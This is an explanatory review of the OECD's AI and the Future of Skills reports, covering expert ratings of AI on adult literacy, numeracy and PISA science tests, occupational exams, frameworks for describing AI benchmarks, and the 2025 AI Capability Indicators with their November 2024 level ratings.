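# The OECD's AI and the Future of Skills reports, Volumes 1 and 2: how to compare AI with human abilities

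## Asking experts whether AI could pass tests written for people

The OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation began the AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS) project in 2019. The project first tried to measure AI's abilities by asking computer scientists whether AI could answer each question on tests written for people. People had already taken these tests, so the OECD could compare the experts' ratings with human scores. One test was the Survey of Adult Skills from the OECD's PIAAC programme, which covers the literacy and numeracy of people aged 16 to 65. Experts rated AI on it in a 2016 pilot, before the project began, and again in 2021 and 2022. The other was the science part of PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, on which experts rated AI in 2022. Each rating applies only to the AI of the year in which it was made.

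### Finding the experts

Elliott's pilot, reported in *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017), brought together 11 computer scientists for two days in May 2016. Six of them returned for the follow-up in December 2021, along with five new experts, most of whom the original group had recommended. The OECD published the follow-up as *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). When this panel disagreed about numeracy, the team added four specialists in mathematical reasoning in September 2022, chosen for their publications and conference record, according to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*.

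Eleven people who mostly know each other may share a view that the wider field does not, so the team tried to recruit more experts for the PISA study. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe the attempt in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023). They listed 170 experienced researchers in 19 countries, 119 recommended by the project's core experts and 51 found through laboratory websites, conference lists and similar sources. In the first email, the team asked for little more than an expression of interest. They sent details of the survey only to those who replied, on the theory that people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one.

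The OECD reports 33 completed surveys from 189 people contacted, but this figure combines two groups recruited in different ways. Nineteen of the 189 were graduate students who had answered an open call, and nobody knows how many others saw the call and didn't respond. Fifteen of the 19 students finished the survey. Of the 170 experienced researchers, 44 replied to the first email and 18 (about 11%) finished. Students therefore made up nearly half of the "larger expert group" in the PISA results.

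The team also tested which incentives would persuade computer scientists to complete a long questionnaire. It randomly divided the experienced researchers into four groups of 11 and offered them EUR 800, co-authorship of a report, both, or nothing. The students all got EUR 250. The combined offer worked best. More than half of the group offered only money finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship. But with 11 people in a group, one person's decision changes the completion rate by nine percentage points, so the ranking is only weak evidence. Respondents put interest in the test questions first among their motives and co-authorship last.

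### The system they had to imagine

Nobody had built an AI system to take PIAAC or PISA, so the experts had to imagine one. In 2016 and 2021, the instructions limited them to "current" techniques, meaning those already described in the research literature, and to one year and USD 1 million of development. In 2021, they had to imagine one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

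Many experts thought the budget was unrealistic. In the literacy discussion, the optimists said that more than USD 10 million would be enough to develop a system that could master the test, but the pessimists replied that money was not the obstacle. For the 2022 rounds, the team replaced the budget figure with the level of effort that goes into a major commercial AI project. It also let experts ignore trivial difficulties with the answer format, such as having to click on a word.

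The response scale also changed. In the pilot, experts could answer Yes, No or Maybe, and discussion showed that some used Maybe for real uncertainty while others meant a weak Yes. From 2021, the team asked how confident experts were that AI could carry out the task, with five steps from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it") and a Don't know option. The 33 new PISA respondents used a continuous scale. The percentages measure the experts' confidence, not AI's success rate. An expert who chooses 75% thinks that AI can probably do the task, but the number doesn't show whether the doubt concerns the AI or the expert's own knowledge of it. The experts therefore also wrote down their reasons for each rating.

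### Rating, discussing and adding up

Research on expert knowledge elicitation, the structured collection of expert judgements, offers two basic ways to get one answer from a group. In the behavioural approach, a few experts talk until they agree. Someone who knows of a system that already does the task can tell the others, and members can defer to whoever knows most. But a forceful speaker may prevail, or discussion may make the group overconfident. In the mathematical approach, many experts rate alone and the organisers average the ratings. Random errors tend to cancel and nobody can dominate, but a vision researcher's guess about language counts for as much as a linguist's. Organisers could give more weight to experts who do well on trial questions, but Baret and colleagues point out that valid weights are hard to obtain and that the procedure may alienate the experts.

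The pilot used an almost purely behavioural method, and the survey of 33 used a purely mathematical one. The team used a modified Delphi method for the other rounds. In a classical Delphi study, experts rate anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and rate again until they converge. The OECD kept the private first round and added discussion. In 2021 the experts received the 113 PIAAC questions a week ahead, had two weeks to rate them online, and could write to each other throughout. Ten days later they met online for four hours. Each expert had a handout comparing their own ratings with the group averages, and they focused on the questions on which they disagreed most. They could change their ratings afterwards.

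None of the experts revised their ratings after the meeting, so the published percentages for 2021 are based on ratings from before the discussion. Whatever the experts learned from one another appears only in the OECD's written account of the meeting. Baret and colleagues suggest that the meeting had already served the purpose of the revision step, since experts often said there how they would now answer, and that it was impractical to push them further after so many questions. The team dropped the step from later studies.

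For PIAAC the team turned ratings into a score by majority rule. It counted 75% and 100% as Yes and 0% and 25% as No, left out Maybe and Don't know, and marked a question as solvable if the Yes votes outnumbered the No votes. Questions with a tie dropped out. The score is then:

number of questions with a Yes majority ÷ number of questions with any majority

For PISA, the team averaged all the ratings for each question, then averaged the results across questions. The OECD regards the majority score as comparable with human results because both are shares of the test's questions, whereas the average only gives a level of confidence. The comparison is valid only to the extent that the majority is right. Elliott had used averages in the 2017 pilot, so the OECD recalculated its results by majority rule before comparing the two years.

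### What the ratings showed

By that rule, AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021, according to the OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*. PIAAC sorts questions and people into levels, from below Level 1 to Level 5. The largest gain was at Level 4 and above, from 20% to 70%, though that group has only 12 questions and the experts tied on two of them in 2021. Adults at Level 3 would get 67% of the whole test right and adults at Level 4 would get 86%, so AI's 80% falls between the two. About nine in ten adults in the participating OECD countries are at Level 3 or below.

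The literacy gain also appears among the six experts who sat on both panels. Based on their majority votes, AI's score rose from 48% to 85%. The statistical evidence is weaker than the OECD's word "significant" implies, with a p-value of 0.08 for the difference between the two panels' average ratings and 0.05 for the six experts. But pre-trained language models had transformed the field between the two assessments, so it would have been odd if the experts had seen no progress.

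The PISA study used 20 published science questions, and experts were less confident that AI could answer the harder ones. The 12 core experts' confidence averaged 78% on easy questions, 62% on medium ones and 56% on hard ones. The 33 new respondents averaged 73%, 53% and 45%.

The numeracy score, by contrast, fell by 14 percentage points between 2016 and 2021/22, to 66%, and by 35 points at Level 4 and above. Despite this, the OECD concluded from the discussions that AI's numeracy capabilities had probably changed little over the period.

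### Why numeracy appeared to fall

In one PIAAC question, test-takers see a travelling salesperson's logbook and work out what her employer owes her for the last trip. The answer is miles times a rate, plus a daily allowance. The OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* recounts that some experts gave AI a high rating on this question because they argued that developers could train a question-answering system on enough similar tables. Others accepted that this might work for the single question but still gave a low rating, because they doubted that anyone could build one system that could also answer all the other questions, with their maps, graphs and photographs.

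The instructions asked for one system, but experts used to building narrow tools did not always follow them. Others went beyond the test and imagined a machine that could reason about numbers as flexibly as a person. The same ambiguity affected the literacy ratings too, but less, because the literacy questions are more alike and closer to what language systems already did. Vasile Rus, a language-processing researcher on both panels, gave an average numeracy rating of 70% in 2016 and 2% in 2021. He explained that he had assumed a more general system the second time.

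Of the 15 people who rated numeracy in 2021 and 2022, five gave average ratings of 20% or less and four gave 80% or more. The majority averaged 62% of the votes, and a single vote decided many questions. Only 18 of the 56 numeracy questions had a two-thirds majority, compared with 48 of 57 in literacy. The experts disagreed more about numeracy even though they were more certain, choosing Maybe or Don't know in 12% of ratings, compared with 20% in literacy. One would expect this if they were interpreting the questions differently.

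When a panel is closely split, one expert can change the majority verdict. Suppose 11 experts rate a question, five at 0%, four at 100% and two at 50%. The two 50% ratings count as Maybe and are excluded, which leaves a five-to-four majority for No, so the question counts as one that AI cannot solve. If one expert then switches from 0% to 100%, perhaps after deciding that a narrow system is good enough, the majority becomes five to four for Yes. The mean rating rises only from 45% to 55%. If the votes were the same on every question in a test, that one expert's switch would raise AI's majority score from 0% to 100%.

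The mean is steadier but also misleading, since 45% suggests a middling performance and nine of the 11 experts don't think AI would perform at that level. In the real data, whether AI's numeracy score rose or fell between 2016 and 2021 depended on which experts were counted. Among the six returning experts, it rose from 54% to 93% at Level 3 and from 20% to 60% at Level 4 and above.

### New instructions

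To fix this, the team described the whole range of tasks before asking for ratings. It gave the four specialists who took part in September 2022 a summary of what PIAAC means by numeracy and what kinds of question the test contains, along with nine sample questions of varying difficulty. Each specialist then had to outline one system for the entire test and rate that system on every question.

The four specialists disagreed less than the 11 experts had in 2021. The standard deviation of the average ratings fell from 35.1 points to 24.0. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the new wording, because the second group was much smaller and made up of different people who knew the subject better, the hypothetical budget was larger, and AI had had nine more months to develop. In 2016, with the old instructions, the standard deviation had been 22.3. The PISA ratings, also collected under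 the new instructions, varied less, but PISA science is mostly text, and the literacy ratings had varied about as little without new instructions.

The discussion is better evidence that the framing helped. All four specialists understood the required system in the same way, but they now differed over what time frame to use. Three thought that, at the pace of recent research, a development effort would succeed in less than a year, and they gave medium to high ratings. The fourth rated the techniques available that day, which could not yet do the test, but agreed that they probably would within a year. AI was advancing fast enough in 2022 that allowing for a year of hypothetical development could change an answer from No to Yes. The OECD concluded that the instructions needed a shorter time frame.

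### Checking the experts against GPT-3.5

Experts can agree and still be wrong, so the PISA study's ratings were useful because they could be checked against an AI system's results. In 2023 the OECD had researchers run GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on PISA questions, 16 of which the experts had rated. The model solved 12 of these. The experts had given high ratings to 11 of the 12 and a rating of 47% to the other. Of the four it failed, they had rated two as more likely solvable than not, at 55% and 62%. The OECD takes this as evidence that experts can judge the state of the art correctly despite their uncertainty.

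Sixteen questions are too few to support that conclusion. If 50% is the cut-off for counting a question as solvable by AI, the experts' published averages match GPT-3.5's results on 13 of the 16. Someone who knew nothing about AI and called every question solvable would have matched on 12, only one fewer than the experts.

The experts were also rating an imagined system that developers had adapted to the test, whereas GPT-3.5 was a general model. Where GPT-3.5 succeeded, the experts should have said Yes, and they nearly always did. Where it failed, an adapted system might still have succeeded, so the ratings of 55% and 62% may not have been mistakes. The comparison could therefore show whether experts had badly underrated AI, but it provided little evidence of whether they had overrated it.

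### The forecasts for 2026

The experts also looked ahead. In 2016 three members of the pilot panel, Ernest Davis, Kenneth Forbus and Art Graesser, rated what AI would be able to do on PIAAC in 2026. In 2021 all 11 panel members made forecasts for the same year. The figures for the harder questions, by majority rule, were these:

| Questions | Rating for 2016 | Rating for 2021/22 | Forecast for 2026, made in 2016 | Forecast for 2026, made in 2021 |
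|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 91% | 100% |
| Literacy, Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 3 | about 80% | 63% | 86% | 100% |
| Numeracy, Level 4 and above | about 75% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

The bottom row looks odd because three experts expected less of AI in 2026 than their full panel credited it with in 2016. The three were the panel's sceptics on numeracy, and a forecast from so few people depends mostly on who they are. The later forecast has broader support. By majority vote, the 11 experts expected AI to solve every question in both tests by 2026, and the four mathematics specialists agreed about numeracy. The panel could not settle what AI could do in 2021 but agreed more easily about 2026, perhaps because the distinction between narrow and general systems mattered less to people who expected both to work by then.

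The best way to check these forecasts is to give a current model the same 113 questions, including the pictures. Scores on related tests rose quickly even in the first years, in line with the forecasts. Schleicher's OECD blog post, *ChatGPT and PISA*, reports that GPT's success rate on a set of PISA mathematics tasks rose from 28% in March 2022 to 46% a year later, and on science tasks from 65% to 85%. By late 2026, AI systems can do mathematics far harder than anything in PIAAC, whose hardest questions require adults to combine statistics or spatial relations in a long text. For the mathematics alone, the 2021 forecast looks right and the 2016 figure of 40% looks much too low. But mathematical ability doesn't show that AI can answer the questions where the difficulty lay in the picture. The 2016 panel gave its lowest numeracy rating to one of these, a count of bottles partly hidden by their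 packaging, which most adults find easy.

### Why the project stayed with small groups

After the PISA study, the OECD decided that more experts add no value, because the core experts and the larger group of newcomers had given similar ratings with a similar spread. The ratings were only roughly similar, however, since the core experts were more confident than the newcomers at every level of difficulty, by 5, 9 and 11 percentage points. The groups also differed in more than size. The core experts had seen the questions in advance, and many of the newcomers were students.

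The stronger argument against large panels is the time and money they take. The project wants to repeat its measurements every few years, and each repeat with a large panel would mean finding specialists and paying honoraria again. If the response rate matched that of 2022, only about one in nine of the experienced researchers on the list would complete the survey. Even the small panels had taken more time and money than the team expected. The team therefore kept the experts it already knew, with whom it could at least discuss what a rating meant, and planned to use them mainly to select and interpret results from tests of actual AI systems.

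## Rating AI on work tasks and using tests built for AI

When experts rated AI on numeracy questions, they disagreed mainly about how general the imagined system had to be. In 2022 the OECD team tried practical tasks from the exams people take to enter an occupation, because these tasks seemed to avoid that problem. The team also worked with AI researchers to review the tests their field runs on actual systems.

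### Why certification exams

Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman give the reasons in Volume 2. A person who does well on a literacy test can probably cope with other texts too, because the test is a sign of a broader ability, but we can't assume this of a machine. An occupational exam depends less on this inference because its tasks are part of the job. People in the trade help examiners choose the tasks, and the pass mark gives a standard of comparison even when the candidates' scores are unpublished.

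The team took 13 tasks from German vocational exams and US licensing and certification exams. The tasks covered six occupations: metalworker, cosmetologist, office assistant, dental assistant, nurse and technical product designer. Two were written questions, and the rest were practical, such as giving a manicure, designing a container lid or moving a paralysed patient.

But these exams are designed for people, so a pass is weaker evidence of a machine's abilities than of a person's. An exam for trainee nurses doesn't check whether they can recognise a bed or tell an arm from a blanket. Elliott notes in *Project goals, constraints and next steps* that the experts spent most of their discussion on capabilities that people acquire without formal teaching, including common sense, perception and movement.

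### Moving a patient, rated twice

Twelve computer scientists rated the 13 tasks online in July 2022 and discussed the results a week later in a three-hour meeting. Kalamova describes the procedure in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*. The experts first rated their confidence that AI could carry out the whole task, using the same five-step scale from 0% to 100% as the PIAAC study. Then they ticked the subtasks that AI could do independently. They were to judge the end result, not the method, and could assume that someone had adapted the materials for a machine.

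Most of them thought AI was not ready for much of the nursing task. Both roboticists and other experts doubted a robot could do the physical subtasks, which involve handling a whole human body. They considered communicating with patients one of the hardest language subtasks.

The experts' average confidence in AI ranged from 10% to 92% across the 13 tasks. They gave much higher ratings to the written questions for dental assistants, which mostly required looking up knowledge, than to tasks that needed dexterity, such as giving a client a perm (19%) or a manicure (35%). For the perm, they thought that AI could select the right materials but could not place the rods correctly. In office work, they trusted AI with spelling and grammar but were less sure that it could write concisely for a particular reader. The experts gave these ratings four months before the release of ChatGPT, which they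 later said had narrowed the gap in language and reasoning.

A robot may be able to do each step of a task and still fail at the whole task, because errors accumulate. If it completes each of ten steps 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will finish the task only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of ten).

Kalamova reports "full consensus" on nine tasks, four that AI could do and five that it could not, but the threshold for consensus was seven of the 12 experts, a bare majority. At least two of the four disputed tasks, the manicure and one product-design task, had only short descriptions. Experts' average confidence across all tasks ranged from 30% for José Hernández-Orallo to 73% for Guillaume Avrin, with the other ten between 40% and 60%.

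The experts had often explained their ratings by naming a capability that AI lacked. In September 2022 the team therefore had them rate capabilities directly, on nine of the 13 tasks. It used 18 categories from a 2017 report by the McKinsey Global Institute, such as sensory perception and fine motor skills, and preselected the few most relevant to each task. Each category had three levels. For each one, experts gave the level that AI had reached and the level that the task required of a human worker. Kalamova then computed, for each expert:

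capabilities on which AI met the human requirement ÷ capabilities rated

Each task's score was the average across experts. For the nursing task, the experts saw a large gap between AI's level and the human requirement, and in their comments they pointed to language, delicate movement and perception. The formula could easily hide such a gap. Suppose that moving a patient takes five capabilities and AI has four of them. The score is 80%, even if the missing one is the dexterity needed to keep the patient from falling. Kalamova acknowledges that the method treats all capabilities as equally important. The method's results agreed with the July ratings for some tasks but not others.

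### Why the experts struggled

The experts did not know how far they could adapt a task for a machine. One expert might imagine a humanoid robot lifting the patient as a nurse does, and another a specialized device that helps the patient move. The robot might work alone or assist a nurse. Each version is a different engineering problem, and the instructions did not specify which one to rate.

Many experts also did not know the occupations. Some searched the internet for nursing and cosmetic procedures before they could answer. One product-design task required a 3D model of a part without specifying whether it was a cup or a car. The instructions for the perm task left out the type of hair, which affects how long the product has to stay on. The team added videos in September. The experts found them useful, though some felt the videos mainly confirmed what they already knew.

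The September questionnaire also created confusion between the level AI had reached and the level the task required. It asked experts to rate AI's current capability "in the context of this occupational task", and some weren't sure whether to rate AI's general ability or only its competence at that task. Many answered "Don't know", and the calculation left those answers out. The level required of humans was unstable too, because some experts expected better social skills from a person than from a machine doing the same job.

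The McKinsey scales made this worse. For fine motor skills, the middle level included picking up an egg and the top level was "high human dexterity", with no level in between. The lowest level of social and emotional sensing had the same examples as the lowest level of ordinary perception: object detection, light and temperature. The experts asked for at least five levels, illustrated with concrete tasks.

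Elliott concluded that occupational tasks are better suited to studying how AI might change work than to measuring what AI can do. The OECD returned to the idea of comparing AI's level of ability with a job's requirements in 2026, when it measured how exposed occupations are to AI.

### Describing a test by its facets

Some exams no longer needed a panel, because by 2023 researchers had given language models the written parts of many professional exams. Staneva and colleagues cite a neurosurgery exam on which GPT-4 scored 83.4%, against an average of 73.7% for human candidates. Such a score is a direct measure, which means someone runs a system on a benchmark, in a competition or in a formal evaluation and records the result. The project had not planned to build its indicators from direct measures, but its experts kept citing them. They also objected that tests for people measure differences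 that matter between people and may miss those that matter for AI.

Thousands of such tests exist, and they vary greatly in quality. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo developed a scheme that describes any AI test by 18 facets, each with two to four possible values. They sorted the facets into three main groups borrowed from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing: validity (whether the test measures what it is meant to measure), consistency (whether it does so dependably) and fairness (whether it treats all systems alike).

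Their worked example was the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. A system reads a sentence such as "The trophy would not fit into the case because it was too big" and has to say what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the case. Four raters described the test as follows, according to Cohn, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Categorising AI Evaluation Instruments*:

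| Group | Facet | What it records | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Purpose | Research or certification | Research (4) |
| | Capability | A general capability or performance on one task | Capability (3), task (1) |
| | Reference | Absolute score or score relative to, say, people | Absolute (4) |
| | Coverage | Representative or biased sample of the domain | Biased (3), representative (1) |
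| | Specificity | Only the intended skill, or contaminated by others | Contaminated (3), specific (1) |
| | Realism | From toy problem to real life | Realistic (2), toy (1), real life (1) |
| Consistency | Judgeability | Automated or manual scoring | Automated (4) |
| | Containedness | Isolation from outside influences | Fully contained (4) |
| | Reproducibility | Whether the same test can be run again | Exact (4) |
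| | Reliability | Whether a repeat gives a similar score | Reliable (3), not applicable (1) |
| | Variation | Fixed, altered or newly generated items | Fixed (3), generated (1) |
| | Adjustability | Whether difficulty can be analysed or adapted | Unstructured (3), adaptive (1) |
| Fairness | Antecedents | Created for AI or adapted from a human test | Created (4) |
| | Ambition | Short-term or long-term goal | Long-term (4) |
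| | Partiality | Whether it favours some systems | Impartial (4) |
| | Objectivity | Loose, customised or independent specification | Independent (4) |
| | Progression | One-off score or development over time | Static (4) |
| | Autonomy | System alone, with people or as a component | Autonomous (4) |

The four raters, all students in AI-related subjects, described 36 tests. All four rated the first 13, and pairs of them rated the other 23. Cohn and Hernández-Orallo consider the coding relatively reliable, but the raters agreed most on facets for which nearly every test has the same value. For example, almost all the tests exist for research, so two raters can agree on Purpose without looking closely.

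The raters disagreed on a third to a half of the tests when rating Capability, Coverage and Specificity, the facets where the OECD most needed a clear answer. Agreement on Capability was even lower in the counts that Cohn and colleagues published for the first 23 tests. Pairs of raters agreed on that facet for four out of ten tests, while coin tosses would have produced agreement on about five. The raters often could not tell from the documentation what a test was supposed to measure, and different papers described the same test differently.

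About half of the 36 tests aimed to measure a capability. Their results were much more likely to depend on other skills too, especially if the tests used language, since reading a question already takes several abilities. This complicates comparison with human skills, because narrow tests give clear results with little relevance to a person's job, and broadening them makes the results more relevant but harder to interpret. Only one of the 36 tested AI working with people, and only one concerned social and emotional skills.

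### Campaigns by two measurement institutes

In an evaluation campaign, an organiser sets a task and measures how well different systems perform it under the same conditions. Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro reviewed campaigns by the French metrology laboratory LNE and the US standards institute NIST, where they had worked, and described eight of them using the 18 facets. The eight were closer to real life than the 36 tests of Cohn and Hernández-Orallo, but fewer had automated scoring or results that others could reproduce exactly. For example, robots in LNE's weeding competition succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time, depending partly on the weather and the growth of the crop, which organisers cannot repeat exactly.

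The wider review gives success rates for dozens of tasks, including more than 99% for face recognition. On NIST's boards for testing the assembly of small parts, fully autonomous robots succeeded less than 20% of the time at inserting pegs and meshing gears, and less than 10% at handling cables and belts. An LNE robot poured liquid from a familiar container every time but did much worse when the container varied.

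These percentages are not comparable. Machine translation scored about 35% under a strict automatic measure that accepted only one version as correct, and over 70% when people judged the translations. Some results also come from evaluation campaigns that ended in 2004 or earlier, so the review does not show what AI could do at any one date.

The human score is often assumed rather than measured. Where people wrote the reference answers, Messina and colleagues set human performance at 100% by definition, because the organisers had removed the cases on which people were unsure. Someone new to the test might well score lower. Some tests also cover tasks that no worker does, such as marking who speaks when in a recording so that another program can transcribe it. A high score on such a task doesn't correspond to any occupational skill.

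### Mapping language tests to human competence

Graham tried to bridge this gap for language. She estimated the minimum competence that a person would need for each research task, in three bands, and placed the best systems of mid-2022 on a scale from early-stage research to superhuman. Her results for 12 areas were:

| Competence a person needs | AI at mid-level | AI at an advanced level | AI at or above human level |
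|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | Open conversation | | Speech recognition |
| Average to high | | Working out what pronouns refer to, classifying texts | Question answering |
| Specialist | Task-based dialogue, labelling the meaning of sentences | Parsing grammar, scoring essays, verifying authorship | Translation, document search |

The order of difficulty of tasks was different for AI than for people. AI matched professionals at translation but was only middling at casual conversation, which almost anyone can manage. How hard tasks are for people therefore isn't enough on its own to rank how hard they will be for machines.

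The evidence for the placements also varies in strength. For translation, Graham could rely on a yearly competition with new texts, in which judges compared systems and human translators without knowing which was which. In other areas, the human-level category meant only that researchers had begun to discuss whether systems matched people. She also classed labelling the meaning of sentences as specialist work, although only the formal notation takes training, and a person with weak literacy can tell who gave the letter to whom in a sentence.

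ChatGPT came out after Graham's first draft, but her 2023 update left her table unchanged, with both kinds of dialogue still at mid-level. The new systems could complete some tasks well through conversation, but not a wide range of them. In open conversation they were fluent but had trouble applying what they learned from the user and working out what words referred to. She added that nobody had yet independently tested the new models on the language benchmarks, and that no suitable benchmark covered so many tasks at once.

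### Numerous, but hard to combine

Elliott drew four conclusions from these reviews. Direct measures are numerous and often rigorous, but they are scattered and lack a common classification. They go out of date quickly because researchers abandon a benchmark once systems solve it. They leave out many human skills. Most either have no human comparison or compare AI with a small or unusual sample of people.

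SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, offers an unusually good comparison with people, but its scores are still hard to interpret. AI systems averaged 71.5 in 2019, compared with 89.8 for people. By October 2023 the leading scores were much higher, but Graham warns that developers could submit up to six times a month and may have tuned their systems to the test. Some of the human scores came from anonymous online workers, who may answer less carefully than experts.

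Direct measures were still scattered and quickly outdated in 2025. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* (2025) describes it as widely acknowledged that evaluations had not kept up with the newest models. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) describes a field that had become more varied as psychologists, economists and safety engineers brought in their own methods. *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, still lists reproducibility and the lack of common definitions among the problems of AI testing.

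Testing has become better organised since Volume 2. In July 2026 a network of governments published a guide for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026), which advises them on how to choose evaluations and draw out a model's full capabilities. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026) lists agreements under which the US government tests models from five leading companies. It also lists joint tests in which Korea and Singapore checked whether AI agents leak data. But much of this work is about safety and security. A test for data leaks doesn't need a human baseline, so the OECD won't learn from more testing of this kind how AI compares with a nurse or an office assistant.

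## Turning the findings into the OECD AI Capability Indicators

By 2023 the project had tried expert ratings and direct measures separately and found gaps in both. Elliott argued in the last chapter of Volume 2 that the OECD needed both, because the best source of evidence changes as AI gets better at a task. While a task is far beyond AI, researchers rarely build tests for it, so only experts can judge AI's ability. Once researchers start working on the task, they produce benchmarks and competitions. Results from these are better evidence than the opinion of an expert who may have missed the latest system, though experts still have to choose among the tests and explain what the tests leave out. When AI can do the task reliably, researchers stop testing it, and expert judgement is again the only source.

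Language includes tasks at all three stages. Researchers no longer need a benchmark to show that a computer can find a web page by keyword. They ran benchmarks such as SuperGLUE on reading and reasoning while systems were catching up with people. The OECD relied on experts' estimates for the most advanced abilities, such as continually adapting to new language without retraining.

Elliott expected experts to agree easily about tasks that are much too easy or much too hard for AI, but the project had not tested this. The scales that the OECD published in 2025 give some reason for doubt. Hallucination, in which large language models invent facts, was still unsolved when experts wrote the scales. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* reports that the knowledge scale places a solution only at the top level, 5, while the metacognition scale places AI's ability to critically evaluate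 its own knowledge at level 3. The OECD attributes this to different views of how hard the problem is.

This test is imperfect, because level 3 on one scale may not be as hard as level 3 on another, and many researchers were already working on hallucination. But experts who agree that AI cannot do a task today can still disagree about how far AI is from doing it. They have to agree on that too before they can put unsolved tasks in order on a scale.

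### From four domains to nine scales

The 2023 plan divided AI capabilities into four domains: language, reasoning and problem solving, perception and movement, and social interaction. For each capability, the team would choose "anchoring tasks", concrete examples that both AI researchers and laypeople could understand. It would arrange these by difficulty to form a scale, favouring tasks that experts ranked consistently. Small teams would then match direct measures to the scale, and other specialists would check their work.

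The OECD published the AI Capability Indicators in beta form in June 2025, with nine scales instead of four domains. Language and social interaction each have their own scale. Reasoning roughly became four scales: problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. Perception and movement became vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI solved long ago to performance that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The anchoring tasks remain mainly as examples within broader descriptions of the levels.

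The tests that started the project became much less important. In 2023 Elliott still expected questions from PISA and PIAAC to illustrate parts of the scales. By 2025 the tests were mainly useful as inspiration for new AI tests, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. Experts also stopped rating AI question by question. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Some reviewers assessed the whole framework, while others assessed a single scale in their own field.

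The published scales also leave out a grouping that Elliott had hoped to try. He had divided capabilities into three groups: basic ones, such as reading, which schools teach nearly everyone; professional ones, such as medical reasoning; and common ones, such as speech and movement, which people mostly acquire without formal teaching. More people might need schooling to find work if AI advanced fastest on the common capabilities, while formal education might matter less if it advanced fastest on the other two groups. Elliott thought AI would displace large numbers of people from work only if it advanced quickly on all three.

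Experts drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release but included in its technical report of November 2025. This is why Bortolaso (2025) counts ten indicators in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, a summary for an EU skills platform.

### How language reached level 3

Graham, who had compared language tests for Volume 2, wrote the language scale with Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro. They used six dimensions: the meaning a system can handle, whether it works with text, speech or other forms, how many languages it covers, its access to knowledge, its reasoning and its ability to learn. The OECD describes the levels in full, and the main steps are these:

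| Level | Meaning, knowledge and reasoning | Languages and forms | Learning | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords, without world knowledge | One language, text only | Rules written by people | Keyword search |
| 2 | Grammatical language, knowledge from one collection of texts | Two forms, the best-resourced languages | Retraining, perhaps with a new design | Parsing grammar |
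| 3 | Reliably correct meaning, some logic and social reasoning | Most forms, a variety of languages | Fine-tuning after training | Scoring essays, classifying texts |
| 4 | Understands context, draws on knowledge from the whole web | All forms, including some languages with little data | Continuous learning between major versions | Dialogue |
| 5 | Grasps style, tone and humour, thinks critically with live knowledge | Any language, learned on the fly from little data | Lifelong learning | Describing video, structured reasoning |

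Researchers divide the field into roughly 40 types of task. The authors sampled half of them, with at least one major benchmark or shared competition for each, and then matched performance on these tasks to the levels. The match is approximate because researchers make a competition harder as systems improve, and the same task can then belong at a higher level.

The indicators rank tasks by how difficult they were for AI, not for people, as Graham's earlier comparison did, so dialogue is two levels above parsing grammar. A rating of 3 in language therefore doesn't mean that AI has the language skills of an average adult.

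The experts placed the best language models of November 2024, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, at the bottom of level 3. The models had wide knowledge and worked in many languages, but they hallucinated, reasoned poorly and could not learn as they went along. The experts still gave them a 3 because the models met most of the level's other requirements. Apple's assistant Siri, which had weaker knowledge, reasoning and coverage of languages, got a 2.

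The rating depends on which of the OECD's two rules is used. In the overview of the ratings, a system must reliably show "most aspects" of a level, while in the chapter on method it must be able to reproduce all aspects of the capability up to that level. Under the second rule, unreliable reasoning and hallucination would probably have kept language models at level 2. The inability to learn continuously is also an odd objection to a level 3 rating, because the scale introduces continuous learning only at level 4.

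### The ratings of November 2024

All nine ratings describe the most advanced systems of November 2024:

| Scale | Level | Systems behind the rating | Main obstacle to a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models | Weak reasoning, hallucination |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, Sony's robot dog AIBO | GPT-4o had no body or identity, AIBO solved only simple problems |
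| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems for tasks such as logistics planning | Language models were unreliable on problems in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system | Little ability to set goals or assess its own work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models and agents | Trouble with unfamiliar information and judging their own knowledge |
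| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | No steady learning from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Leading vision systems | Large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factories | Clutter and changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery and factory robots | Tasks with several steps, working with people |

No single system had this whole profile. AI's level 3 rating for creativity came from AlphaZero's surprising strategies, while language models were typically at level 2. In problem solving, language models could take on problems described in ordinary words, a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1. The OECD rated AI at level 2 for problem solving because symbolic programs outperform people in narrow areas.

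The table also does not show that AI was better at creativity than at problem solving. Each scale places what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so almost any field with some progress would be rated near the middle. The OECD acknowledges that this is partly why every rating is a 2 or a 3.

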